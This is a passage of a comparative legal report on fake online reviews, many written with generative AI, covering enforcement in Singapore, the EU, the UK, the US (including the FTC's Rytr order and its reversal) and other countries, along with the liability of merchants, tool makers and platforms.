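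The main change for a merchant that uses fake reviews would be who can punish it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission wants to enforce some of these rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements with an EU-wide dimension. Suppose a kettle brand has a worldwide turnover of €50 million, including €10 million from the countries where it used fake reviews. The maximum fine under national law must currently be at least 4% of the €10 million, or €400,000. The Commission could fine it up to 6% of the €50 million, or €3 million. A merchant that sells in only one country would still deal with its national authority.

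The proposed rules on influencers would also affect some endorsements made with AI. An influencer would have to label each paid message as an advertisement or commercial collaboration, and the brand would have to make sure the influencer complied. The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. This fits an agency that owns a computer-generated character and rents it to brands. It may not fit a brand that invents a character to promote its own products, because nobody pays the character or its owner. The general ban on misleading consumers would still apply to that brand.

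Point 23c remains the law for now. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply only twelve months after it entered into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' first assessment, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), leaves open whether the proposal can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

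### Lambency Detailing in Singapore

Singapore has gone furthest in acting against a merchant that used generative AI to write reviews. Quantum Globe, which cleans and polishes cars under the name Lambency Detailing, had ChatGPT write reviews in its customers' names. In July 2025, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) reported that the company had admitted posting fake reviews on the car marketplace Sgcarmart for two years. This was easy because Sgcarmart accepted reviews through a QR code and did not require an account.

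The case began when a customer found a review under her name and complained. CCCS then contacted other customers, and seven more confirmed that the company had used their names, number plates and photographs of their cars without consent. The real details must have made the reviews more convincing, but they also gave investigators people to contact. A merchant that has ChatGPT invent its customers gives investigators no one to contact, but it might still be caught, since CCCS also used software to find batches of suspicious five-star reviews on certain dates.

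Quantum Globe promised to stop posting fake reviews and to remove any review confirmed as fake within eight working days. For six months, it also had to run a channel for reporting fake reviews and post notices on Sgcarmart, and wherever else it marketed the brand online, telling customers that it had posted them. Its director personally undertook not to engage in unfair practices or help any business under his control to do so, which makes it harder for him to do the same thing through another company.

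CCCS announced no refunds, and Singapore's fair trading law gave it no power to fine Quantum Globe. Its alternative was to ask a court for an injunction. The public notices probably hurt a business that depends on its reputation, but the company kept whatever it had earned from two years of fake ratings. It had to notify only the customers whose details it had used between October 2024 and January 2025. In September 2026 the commission accused a man of supplying fake reviews, some of them AI-generated, to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

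### Australia, Canada, Japan, India and China

The Australian Consumer Law bans false or misleading testimonials, and a court treats a disputed testimonial as misleading unless the business produces some evidence that it isn't. This rule is useful against AI-generated testimonials because the business would need evidence of a real customer. In November 2022 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for companies to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of turnover during the breach. Courts have imposed much less in review cases. In 2020 the booking service HealthEngine was ordered to pay A$2.9 million, partly for editing about 3,000 patient reviews to remove criticism or embellish them.

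Canada's Competition Act covers misleading claims in general and has a separate provision on testimonials. A business that publishes a testimonial must be able to show that the person had already published it or had approved it in writing, which a merchant can't do for a customer invented by a chatbot. The maximum civil penalty for a company's first breach is C$10 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater, and 3% of worldwide revenue can apply if the benefit can't be determined. Bell Canada paid C$1.25 million in 2015 because employees had reviewed its apps without disclosing where they worked, much like what the CMA suspects at Dignity. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still openly using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and specialised websites that coordinate people or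 bots.

Since October 2023, Japan has treated advertising that hides its commercial source as a misleading representation. The rule covers a review that a merchant writes with a chatbot and posts as a customer's, because the merchant is the real source. The Consumer Affairs Agency first used the rule in June 2024, against a clinic that had offered patients cheaper flu vaccinations for four- or five-star ratings on Google Maps. The agency can order a business to stop and to tell the public, but it cannot impose a surcharge on sales for hidden advertising, as it can for false claims about quality. A company that defies the order faces a criminal fine of up to ¥300 million.

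India's e-commerce rules of 2020 forbid sellers from posing as consumers to post reviews. Under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, the national consumer authority can fine a business or an endorser up to 1 million rupees for a misleading advertisement, and up to 5 million for a repeat. The authority has used this power against exam-coaching companies that advertised real successful candidates without disclosing that they had only attended free interview practice.

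China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses to mislead consumers about their user reviews and forbids anyone to organise fake reviews for another business. The maximum fine is 2 million yuan, and in serious cases the authorities can also revoke the business's licence. A revision that took effect in October 2025 also bans abusing platform rules to attack competitors with fake reviews. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content.

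### The laws compared

The table shows the legal position of a company that uses fake reviews to promote its own products. A dash means that none of the cases described above involved AI.

| Jurisdiction | Who is liable | Knowledge needed | Maximum sanction | AI case so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Business that writes or buys the review | None stated for writing; knew or should have known for buying | $53,088 per violation | TruHeight (software wrote comments; the FTC did not say whether it was generative AI) |
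| United Kingdom | Trader that submits or commissions it | None stated | 10% of global turnover, or £300,000 if greater | – |
| European Union | Trader that submits or commissions it | None stated | Set nationally; in coordinated cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | – |
| Singapore | Supplier that misleads consumers | None for a false claim | Undertaking or court injunction | Lambency Detailing (ChatGPT) |
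| Australia | Business that makes the false claim | None for a civil penalty | A$50 million or more (2022) | – |
| Canada | Business that makes the claim or publishes the testimonial | None for a civil penalty, but a business that took proper care can avoid one | C$10 million or more for a first breach | – |
| Japan | Business behind the hidden advertising | None stated | Order to stop; up to ¥300 million for defying it | – |
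| India | Seller, advertiser or endorser | None stated, but an endorser can plead that it made proper checks | 1 million rupees; 5 million for a repeat | – |
| China | Business that misleads, or that helps another to | None stated | 2 million yuan and loss of licence | – |

None of these countries makes it unlawful to have AI write a review. In each, the merchant is liable because the review misleads people about the customer, the experience or the merchant's part in it. Even in the Lambency case, Quantum Globe would have broken the same law if an employee had typed the reviews. A merchant therefore faces no extra penalty for using AI, even though AI lets it produce thousands of fakes.

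Singapore is the only one of the nine where the usual outcome is a promise to stop, with a court order as the fallback. Japan comes close, but its orders are binding and a company can't avoid one by negotiating. The UK's CMA also accepts undertakings, but it can ask for more in them because it could fine the merchant instead. India fines merchants, but its limit of 1 million rupees is only about $11,000, which a large online seller could treat as a cost of advertising.

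## Liability of companies that sell review-writing tools or fake reviews

The main argument for pursuing suppliers is that stopping one company that writes fake reviews, or sells software for writing them, would affect all its customers at once. A fined merchant can treat the fine as an advertising cost and go back to the same supplier, which its competitors can also use. Suppliers are also easier to spot than the merchants that buy from them, because suppliers have to advertise.

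The argument against liability is that the supplier has no contact with shoppers, so it deceives nobody directly, and that its product may have honest uses. The FTC has taken both positions in the same case. It acted against the maker of an AI writing tool in September 2024 but concluded fifteen months later that the company had done nothing unlawful.

### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sells a generative AI writing assistant. Subscribers choose from 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots, and the software drafts the text. In April 2021 Rytr added a use case called "Testimonial & Review", and the FTC's case concerned only that feature.

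Rytr users chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed in a few words and could ask for up to three versions. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the software made up the rest. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr produced a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user, who entered a roofing company and an inspection, received a review written as if by a roofer who had been a client for two years. The FTC reasoned that anyone who published such text would almost certainly be publishing something false.

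Twenty-four subscribers used the feature to generate over 10,000 reviews each, 114 generated over 1,000 and 630 generated over 100. In December 2022, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches. Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited text, so those reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent each. Another subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and another generated hundreds for garage-door repair companies in thirteen cities. A fourth signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

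The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and with providing the means and instrumentalities of deception, by giving subscribers a tool to write false reviews. On unfairness, it argued that the feature was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, causing shoppers to waste money and honest sellers to lose sales. It saw no offsetting benefits because, in its view, the feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

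Rytr settled under an order that required no payment but banned it for twenty years from selling any service that was, in the FTC's words, "dedicated to or advertised" as generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr could keep its other features, including those that a user could, with effort, use to write a review.

Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the FTC's settlement with Rytr, arguing that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how well the law is enforced. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, warned the FTC of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry. The law firm Kelley Drye found the main charge unusual because the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted a review written with Rytr. When the FTC accuses a supplier of providing the means of deception, it normally also accuses someone of the deception itself.

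### The two dissents

Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against the case. Their objections, published with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), both started from that gap in the evidence.

Holyoak argued that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews. Rytr offered up to three versions for comparison, which would make little sense if the company expected users to post the text unread. She thought even an invented detail could help. A dog owner who reads the made-up line about shedding might remember that the dog has actually been shedding more, correct the draft and publish a more useful review.

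This is a fair description of how an ordinary customer might use the feature. It doesn't explain the 39,200 handbag reviews, which come to more than 1,200 a day, too many for anyone to correct from memory. Holyoak accepted in a footnote that several of the FTC's examples seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them, but pointed out that the FTC could not show that anyone had.

Ferguson concentrated on the means-and-instrumentalities charge. The doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops knew the truth, so the manufacturer had not deceived them, but the Supreme Court held it responsible for giving them the means to deceive their customers. Ferguson argued that the case against Rytr went much further, because a rule that suppliers break the law whenever somebody might use their products to deceive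 would also cover the makers of pencils, paper, printers and smartphones.

Ferguson drew a comparison with copyright law. In the Betamax case of 1984, the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), it held file-sharing companies liable because they had distributed their software with the aim of promoting infringement. Ferguson concluded that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable for the unlawful ones only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. The FTC had itself proposed the same limit on suppliers' liability in early 2024, after objections to its draft rule on impersonating governments and businesses.

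Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the review feature had no legitimate use, but he thought it could help people write honest reviews. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raised a First Amendment problem.

### Why the FTC set the order aside

Ferguson was chairman by 2025, and in July of that year the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025 (MLex, *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation*, 2025) by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's agreement. In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

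The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the reasoning of the dissents. The FTC found that the complaint had not described a violation of the law, so the settlement protected nobody. It identified "at least three" situations in which a supplier can be liable under the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine and cited a precedent for each.

**The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.** In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (Judge Kalodner, 1963), a manufacturer gave its distributors price lists that were then used to misrepresent the usual retail prices of its products. The court upheld the finding against Regina. The FTC distinguished Rytr on the ground that its customers, not the company, might have created deceptive material.

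That distinction is debatable because Rytr's software made up the dog's shiny coat. A better distinction is that Regina's price lists were already false when they left the company. Rytr's draft went to a user who knew whether they owned a dog, and it could mislead a shopper only if the user posted it without correcting it.

**The product is inherently deceptive.** The precedent concerns punchboards, which were boards with rows of sealed holes. A customer paid to punch out a slip of paper and won a prize if it had a winning number. In *Nate Gellman, Burt Horwitz and Peter Podany v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961), Judge Vogel upheld an order against a Minneapolis wholesaler that sold the boards to shops by catalogue. In 2025 the FTC decided that a product with a legitimate use for consumers is not inherently deceptive, and that Rytr's review-writing tool had such a use because it could write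 a first draft for the user to edit.

**The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.** In *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), a company had bought the name of a famous American watchmaker and licensed it to a clock importer for at least $50,000 a year. The importer sold distributorships for German clocks with advertisements about a "famous 109-year firm" that had no connection to the clocks. The licensor's officers received many complaints but did nothing for months, and cancelled the licence only after the FTC had brought its case. Judge Duffy held that they could not "sit back and ignore the complaints".

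In the Rytr case, the FTC accepted that the company's records showed some users generating thousands of reviews. But the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that these users were deceiving anyone.

The FTC rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint had shown neither that injury was likely nor that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits. The FTC's evidence of those benefits was weak. It quoted the complaint's statement that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, but those qualities also help people who write fake reviews.

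### Pencils, printers and punchboards

Almost anything, even a pencil, can help somebody lie, and a law that punished every maker for every possible misuse would be absurd. This objection defeats the broadest version of the case against Rytr, but it is less convincing against a feature with one purpose. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's feature was labelled for testimonials and added claims of its own, such as that a dog's coat was shinier. The 2024 order covered only services dedicated to reviews or advertised for writing them, so it did not extend to tools like pencils.

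The punchboard cases fit such a feature better, and they were harder on suppliers than the FTC's summary suggests. Vogel relied on an earlier decision, *Peerless Products* (1960), in which the court considered what the boards were "designed and used primarily" for. Peerless sold many of its boards blank and argued that its customers had added the prizes themselves. It also argued that the boards could be used for cash prizes, which the order did not cover. The court rejected both defences. In *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission*, another maker lost after arguing that it sold only the boards and not the goods that people won with them.

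Under *Peerless*, a possible lawful use did not excuse selling a product whose main use was unlawful. The 2025 order seems to treat any legitimate use as enough. Vogel also wrote that whether the Gellmans knew how customers would use the boards was "without significance", and that the FTC did not have to prove that any sales were made with them. These statements are hard to reconcile with dismissing a complaint because it does not identify a published review.

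The comparison is limited because the courts condemned punchboards as lotteries, whether or not anyone was deceived. A shop that used a "merchandise board" as intended always broke the law, while someone who uses a review template as intended breaks no law if the review is true. Under the older test, Rytr would be liable only if people mostly used the feature to write fake reviews, which depends on the facts.

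According to the complaint, Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. Its prices ranged from $90 a year for the cheaper plan to $348 for twelve monthly payments on the more expensive one, so that revenue equals roughly 11,000 to 42,000 full-year subscriptions. By this estimate, the 630 subscribers who generated over 100 reviews were at most about 6% of paying customers, so most customers may have used the feature honestly or not at all.

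Counting reviews instead of users gives a different result. The complaint's figures imply that those 630 people generated at least 480,000 reviews. Honest drafts would outnumber these only if 42,000 subscribers had each written about a dozen. The FTC did not say how many reviews everybody else generated, but it seems likely that most of the feature's output was not based on a real customer's experience. The punchboard courts never had to decide whether "used primarily" refers to users or to output.

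The 2024 complaint was weak mainly because the FTC did not trace any of the reviews to a website. It had the text of many of them, some with distinctive phrases an investigator could have searched for. If the FTC had found a few hundred of the garage-door reviews on Google, the dissenters would have had a much harder time arguing against the complaint.

### What the order leaves open

The clearest gap in the 2025 order is that nothing in it protects a tool maker that keeps serving a subscriber after being warned about that subscriber's reviews. Suppose Amazon removes 5,000 reviews generated by one subscriber and sends the maker a list of them. If the maker keeps taking that subscriber's $29 a month, it is in much the same position as the Waltham company, which kept collecting royalties while complaints arrived.

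It is less clear whether a maker's own usage records can give it reason to know of abuse. A rule that they never can would encourage companies not to look at them, while a rule that they always can would require companies to monitor what their customers write, which is burdensome and intrusive. Makers could avoid much of the problem by capping the number of reviews a customer can generate. Very few honest people need a hundred reviews a month, so a maker with a cap would lose little business and could show that it had tried to prevent abuse.

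The order interprets only federal law, so a state attorney general could bring a similar case under state law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, argued in comments to the FTC that section 5 of the FTC Act does not displace state laws on deceptive practices unless a business cannot comply with both. But courts in many states give weight to the FTC's reading of its own statute, so a tool maker could cite the order in its defence.

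A future Commission could also change its mind. The two commissioners who set the order aside, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat Commission, Broadband Breakfast reported. No judge has ruled on the 2024 theory or the 2025 one. Holyoak had complained that agencies use settlements to establish legal theories that a court would probably reject. Similarly, an agency that drops a case with the defendant's consent doesn't have to defend its reasoning in court. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* treats the 2025 decision as a real limit on the doctrine, and it probably is for the present FTC.

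The FTC also had no reason to consider Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A tool maker might raise it as a further defence.

### Reputifly in Singapore

In September 2026 Singapore's consumer regulator, CCCS, took action against a seller of fake reviews. Julian Tung Yan Kai is the sole director of Reputifly, which ran the websites BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), Tung had been selling fake reviews since 2023 or earlier, and about 100 businesses had bought them. The reviews appeared on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot.

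Reputifly handled the whole process. AsiaOne describes reviews whose wording AI varied, a dashboard that drew on the clients' real reviews, and people recruited through Telegram who posted the fakes for money. Clients bought packages of reviews, which the posters submitted at intervals. Reputifly also offered a rating calculator. It presumably showed a client how many fakes it needed, which is easy to work out. If our kettle has 40 reviews averaging 3.2 stars and the merchant wants an average of 4.5, the number of extra five-star reviews required is

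40 × (4.5 − 3.2) ÷ (5 − 4.5) = 104.

The supplier admitted aiding and abetting its clients' unfair practices. It had generated the reviews, recruited and paid people to post them, and taken steps to make them look authentic. It agreed to stop and to publish an apology on Reputifly's website for six months, and it volunteered to donate the proceeds to charity.

The first phase of the investigation covered 47 of the clients. Forty-five admitted buying fake reviews and undertook to remove them and to display a public apology for six months online and at their premises. The other two would not give undertakings on CCCS's terms and are still under investigation. A second phase covers the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought fake reviews. CCCS has also urged suppliers and buyers to come forward, and promised to look favourably on those who do so before it opens a case.

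A complaint about Lambency Detailing led CCCS to one business, whereas investigating one supplier led it to about 100, which supports the argument for pursuing suppliers. The FTC, by contrast, has announced no action against the vendor that allegedly supplied TruHeight's bots.

The deterrent may be weak, however. Reports of the settlement mention no fine. CCCS has no power to impose one, so the two businesses that refused risk little more than a court order to stop. Other suppliers appear to be active. The day before the announcement, CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) reported finding six businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, that had commissioned fake reviews from two suppliers.

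Reputifly's case differs from Rytr's, although AI wrote text for both, because Tung knew that the reviews were fake. He paid the people who pretended to be customers, and would have been liable in the United States even on the FTC's 2025 view of the law. Rytr's closer counterpart in Singapore is OpenAI, whose ChatGPT wrote the reviews for Lambency Detailing. CCCS announced action only against the company that posted those reviews and its director, in what Baker McKenzie (2025) describes as Singapore's first enforcement case over AI-written fake reviews.

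### A chatbot, a template and a posting service

A supplier's liability differs sharply depending on whether our kettle merchant gets fifty fake reviews from a general chatbot, from a template like Rytr's, or from a service like Reputifly that also posts them.

| Legal test | General chatbot | Dedicated testimonial template | Service that also posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies deceptive material (*Regina*) | Probably not | Disputed; the FTC's answer in 2025 was no | Yes |
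| Product is inherently deceptive (*Gellman*) | No | Disputed; the FTC's answer in 2025 was no | Yes |
| Knows or has reason to know (*Waltham Watch*) | Usually only after a warning | Possibly, from its records | Yes |
| Writes, creates or sells a fake review (US rule) | Probably not | Probably not, but untested | Yes |
| Offers traders a service that facilitates fake reviews (UK) | Probably not | Depends on how the maker offers it | Yes |
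| Submits false reviews (EU) | No | No | Yes |

The chatbot is the easiest case, because reviews are a tiny part of what it writes and many of them are honest. A request may still show that a merchant wants fake reviews, since someone who asks for fifty reviews by fifty different people is almost certainly not a real customer. It is unclear whether a company "has reason to know" something that only its software has processed. Many chatbots can now also use a web browser, and one that posted the fifty reviews itself would be doing part of what Reputifly does, although its maker might not know.

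The FTC took conflicting positions on the template in 2024 and 2025. Much depends on its design. A template that asked what the user bought and what happened, and added nothing to the answers, would be hard to challenge. Merchants could also put it to good use by drafting a testimonial from a customer's comments and sending it to the customer for approval. A template that needs only a product name and makes up the experience is much closer to a punchboard.

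The US rule on fake reviews makes it unlawful to "write, create, or sell" one, and its text has no knowledge requirement. The FTC announced its complaint against Rytr shortly before the rule took effect and based it only on the FTC Act, so the case did not test whether the rule's wording covers tool makers. Rytr charged a monthly price for software, regardless of how many reviews a customer wanted, and most people would not call that selling reviews. "Create" is a greater risk for a tool maker because its software does produce the text. The maker's best defense is that the rule defines a consumer review as a published evaluation, and a draft on a user's screen has not been published. The present Commission is also very unlikely to read the rule as making tool makers liable without knowledge, because that would revive the theory the FTC has just rejected.

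None of this would help a broker that sold fifty reviews as a text file and left the merchant to post them, because it would be selling the reviews themselves to a buyer who plainly meant to publish them. Reputifly's business falls within all three verbs.

### British and EU law on suppliers

The UK has the most direct rule on suppliers, because the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews. The CMA would therefore not have to find a published review, which is the evidence the FTC lacked against Rytr. The Act does not require the supplier to know what a particular client did.

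The word "facilitate" could cover a chatbot or even a word processor, which is Ferguson's pencil objection. A court would probably avoid this by asking what the service is offered for, since a general chatbot is not offered for writing fake reviews. A company that advertised "five-star reviews in seconds, no customers needed" would face liability as soon as it published the advertisement. Rytr's feature would fall between the two because its name fitted honest and fake reviews equally, so the CMA would have to rely on how it worked. A British company with Rytr's revenue, roughly £3 million a year, could be fined up to about £300,000.

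The CMA has not yet used this part of the ban. None of its five current investigations into reviews concerns a company accused of selling fakes. However, the law firm Wiggin (2026) cites the investigations in advising businesses never to "solicit or facilitate" fake reviews.

EU law contains no such ban on facilitation. Point 23c, the blacklist's ban on submitting false reviews, is not limited to reviews of the trader's own products, so it can reach a broker that posts reviews for a client. It does not reach a company that only supplies text or software, because that company submits nothing. The directive as a whole protects consumers from traders, and a tool maker that sells to merchants does not deal with the shoppers who are misled.

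National law fills part of this gap. In Germany, for example, someone who deliberately helps a business compete unfairly can be liable along with it. Because intent must be proved, this rule is more useful against brokers than against tool makers. Likewise, the Polish authority fined companies that sold reviews, not companies whose software could write them.

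## Liability of platforms that publish reviews

Supporters of platform liability argue first that platforms hold account and purchase records that shoppers and regulators cannot see. A marketplace can use these records to find and delete a fake review of a kettle without knowing who arranged it, even if the merchant is insolvent, abroad or using a false name. The marketplace also profits from fake reviews, because it takes a commission on every kettle they help to sell.

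The main argument against making platforms liable for fake reviews is that they would remove too many honest ones. No platform can identify every fake, and a law that punishes platforms only for the fakes they miss gives them a reason to delete any doubtful review. A hotel guest who used a chatbot to write an honest review could lose it, and so could a customer whose complaint the merchant falsely reports as fake. A law can also penalise wrongful removal, but then platforms risk a penalty for either mistake.

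Cost is another problem, because Amazon can spread its investigators' salaries over far more sales than a three-person site that lists local plumbers. If a strict duty made the small site close its review pages, customers would depend even more on the large platforms. Many people also think it is wrong to hold a company liable for what somebody else wrote.

The United States has largely accepted these objections. The United Kingdom has imposed a duty on platforms anyway, and the EU mainly requires them to disclose how they check reviews and to act on complaints.

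### Section 230 and reviews

Two New York cases from the 1990s explain the American position. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which cannot read everything it stocks, and held that the company was not liable for a newsletter it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court treated Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous post that accused a brokerage of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under these rulings, a service that tried to remove bad posts risked more liability than one that did nothing.

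Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. A platform is therefore protected when it leaves a fake review up and, in most cases, when it takes a genuine one down.

This protection doesn't end when the platform learns of the problem. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted ads for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number in them. Zeran received many abusive calls and repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable. It reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever people complained about.

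Courts have applied Section 230 to reviews and ratings in several cases. In *Gentry v. eBay* (2002), buyers of sports memorabilia with forged autographs argued that eBay's seller ratings had misled them because the dealers had inflated the ratings with false praise. A California court ruled for eBay because the ratings came from users' comments. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp had turned a customer's complaint into its own statement by giving it a star rating. A federal appeals court disagreed because Yelp only combined the ratings that users had entered.

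In *Nemet Chevrolet v. Consumeraffairs.com* (2009), a car dealer could not match several complaints on a review site to any of its customers and alleged that the site had made them up. Section 230 would not have protected the site if it had invented the complaints, but the appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the dealer's failure to find matching customers did not make it plausible that the site had written them. A merchant who suspects a platform of using a chatbot to write reviews would have the same difficulty, because the platform holds the evidence.

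A platform remains liable for what it says or helps to create. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), marketers promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites with made-up reader comments. The appeals court denied Section 230 protection to the company that ran the marketing network, because it had taken part in the deception. In the FTC's case against Roomster, a room-rental site, a judge ruled in 2023 that Section 230 did not cover the company's own claims that its listings were verified. A marketplace that promises "only genuine reviews" could be liable for that promise, although it is not liable for the reviews.

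### Text written by the platform's own AI

Amazon began showing AI-written summaries of customer reviews on its product pages in 2023, and other platforms have similar features. These summaries are harder to fit under Section 230 because the platform's software writes sentences that no customer wrote. The statute treats a company as a provider of information if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing it.

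A platform's best argument for Section 230 protection of an AI-generated review summary is that the summary condenses what customers wrote, just as Yelp's star ratings did. But averaging star ratings is arithmetic, while writing a summary involves choosing what to mention and how to word it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it was not meant to protect generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content loses protection when it goes beyond selecting, analysing or digesting what others have written. A review summary is arguably a digest, so his remark doesn't settle whether Section 230 protects it.

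A platform's liability for a mistake in an AI-generated review summary probably depends largely on where the mistake came from. If fifty fake reviews claim that a kettle boils in forty seconds and the summary repeats the claim, the platform has passed on other people's falsehood. The platform has a much weaker case for protection if no review mentioned the boiling time and the software generated the claim itself.

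Without Section 230, the general ban on deception would apply to a platform's summary of fake reviews. The statement "Customers say it boils in forty seconds" could be deceptive even if it accurately reflects the reviews, because the customers don't exist.

AI tools that help customers write reviews raise a similar problem. Suppose a buyer types "good kettle" and the platform's software suggests a paragraph praising the quiet boil and drip-free spout. If the buyer posts it unchanged, the platform has helped create a review of an experience it knows nothing about. The platform is more closely involved than Rytr was, because it both drafts and publishes the text.

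### The FTC's exemption for hosting reviews

The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews largely exempts platforms. Its provisions on buying fake reviews and getting them from insiders do not apply to a business that merely hosts reviews, which the FTC defines as providing the technology that lets people see or hear reviews consumers have submitted. Amazon had proposed a wider definition that included collecting and moderating reviews. The FTC rejected it as going beyond the core of hosting, but confirmed that a business keeps the exemption if it asks customers for reviews or averages their ratings.

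Three industry groups had asked for protection limited to companies with reasonable processes for finding and removing fake reviews, but the exemption has no such condition. This part of the rule therefore treats a platform that ignores fake reviews the same as one that spends heavily on removing them.

Consumer Reports wanted the FTC to hold platforms responsible for failing to take reasonable measures against deceptive reviews. Other commenters proposed identity checks, proof of purchase and public data about reviews, and Truth in Advertising asked the FTC to state that including fakes in a product's average rating is deceptive. The FTC adopted none of these. It added that platforms may still "bear significant responsibility for combatting fake reviews", but that remark is not a binding rule.

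The exemption does not protect a platform that writes or sells fake reviews, or a retailer that uses them as testimonials. The FTC also considers testimonials to be outside Section 230.

The rule's ban on secretly withholding negative reviews is stricter, at least for businesses that sell the products under review. A shop may withhold reviews it reasonably believes are fake, provided it applies the same standard to praise and criticism. One commenter feared this would give sellers an easy excuse to hide criticism, and another wanted shops to publish how many reviews they had withheld at each star rating. The FTC did not require that, so outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a shop is withholding fake reviews or real complaints.

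The FTC rule's provision on suppressed reviews covers only reviews that shoppers cannot see at all, however they sort them. If a shop moves its one-star reviews to the last page, the FTC would have to rely on the general ban on deception. The provision probably doesn't cover a site like Yelp, because Yelp doesn't sell the meals its users review.

### Sitejabber's star ratings

The FTC can still act against a platform, as it did in November 2024 against Sitejabber, a review platform that uses AI. According to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, Sitejabber asked shoppers to rate their experience as soon as they had paid, then displayed the answers as reviews of products they had not yet received. Visitors saw an explanation only if they moved the cursor over the right parts of the page.

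One online furniture seller had 83,153 reviews on Sitejabber and an average of 4.72 stars. Without the ratings collected at the checkout, it would have had 1,443 reviews averaging 2.19. The average of the checkout ratings alone was therefore

(83,153 × 4.72 − 1,443 × 2.19) ÷ (83,153 − 1,443) ≈ 4.76.

The checkout ratings may all have been honest, since they came from real customers who had little reason to complain before their orders arrived. Sitejabber deceived readers by presenting these ratings of the shopping experience as ratings from customers who had already received what they bought. Section 230 would probably not have protected Sitejabber, because the misrepresentation was its own, but the company settled and no court considered the point.

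The FTC also charged Sitejabber with providing the means of deception, because its clients could use the inflated ratings on their own sites and in search advertisements. Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case, supported this charge because he thought the tool had no purpose except to deceive. The rule on fake reviews did not cover the conduct, so the FTC could not seek penalties, and its proposed order required no payment and only banned similar misrepresentations. In the United States, a platform's risk therefore comes mainly from what it tells shoppers about its reviews, and a careful platform can avoid that risk by making few claims about them.

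### The British duty to keep fakes out

In the United Kingdom, a platform can break the law by failing to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake reviews, even if it says nothing misleading itself. The CMA lists search engines, marketplaces, social media, specialist review sites and booking agents among the publishers with this duty. The duty also covers reviews that hide an incentive and false or misleading "consumer review information", meaning anything derived from reviews, such as star ratings, review counts and rankings.

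The CMA expects publishers to have a published policy that clearly bans fake reviews. The CMA's *Short guide for businesses publishing consumer reviews* says they will probably also have to detect suspicious reviews, investigate them and act on what they find. For example, they may need to put a warning on a merchant's page or ban a user. The CMA's *Reviews*, a guide for review sites, adds that sites should check positive and negative reviews alike, explain why a review might not appear, and disclose commercial ties with the businesses they list.

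Deleting fake reviews is not enough if the platform leaves the rating and review count unchanged. If it removes the 104 fakes that lifted our kettle from 3.2 stars to 4.5 but still shows 4.5 stars and 144 reviews, shoppers who look only at the rating are no better off. The CMA gives failing to update the figures promptly as an example of misleading publication.

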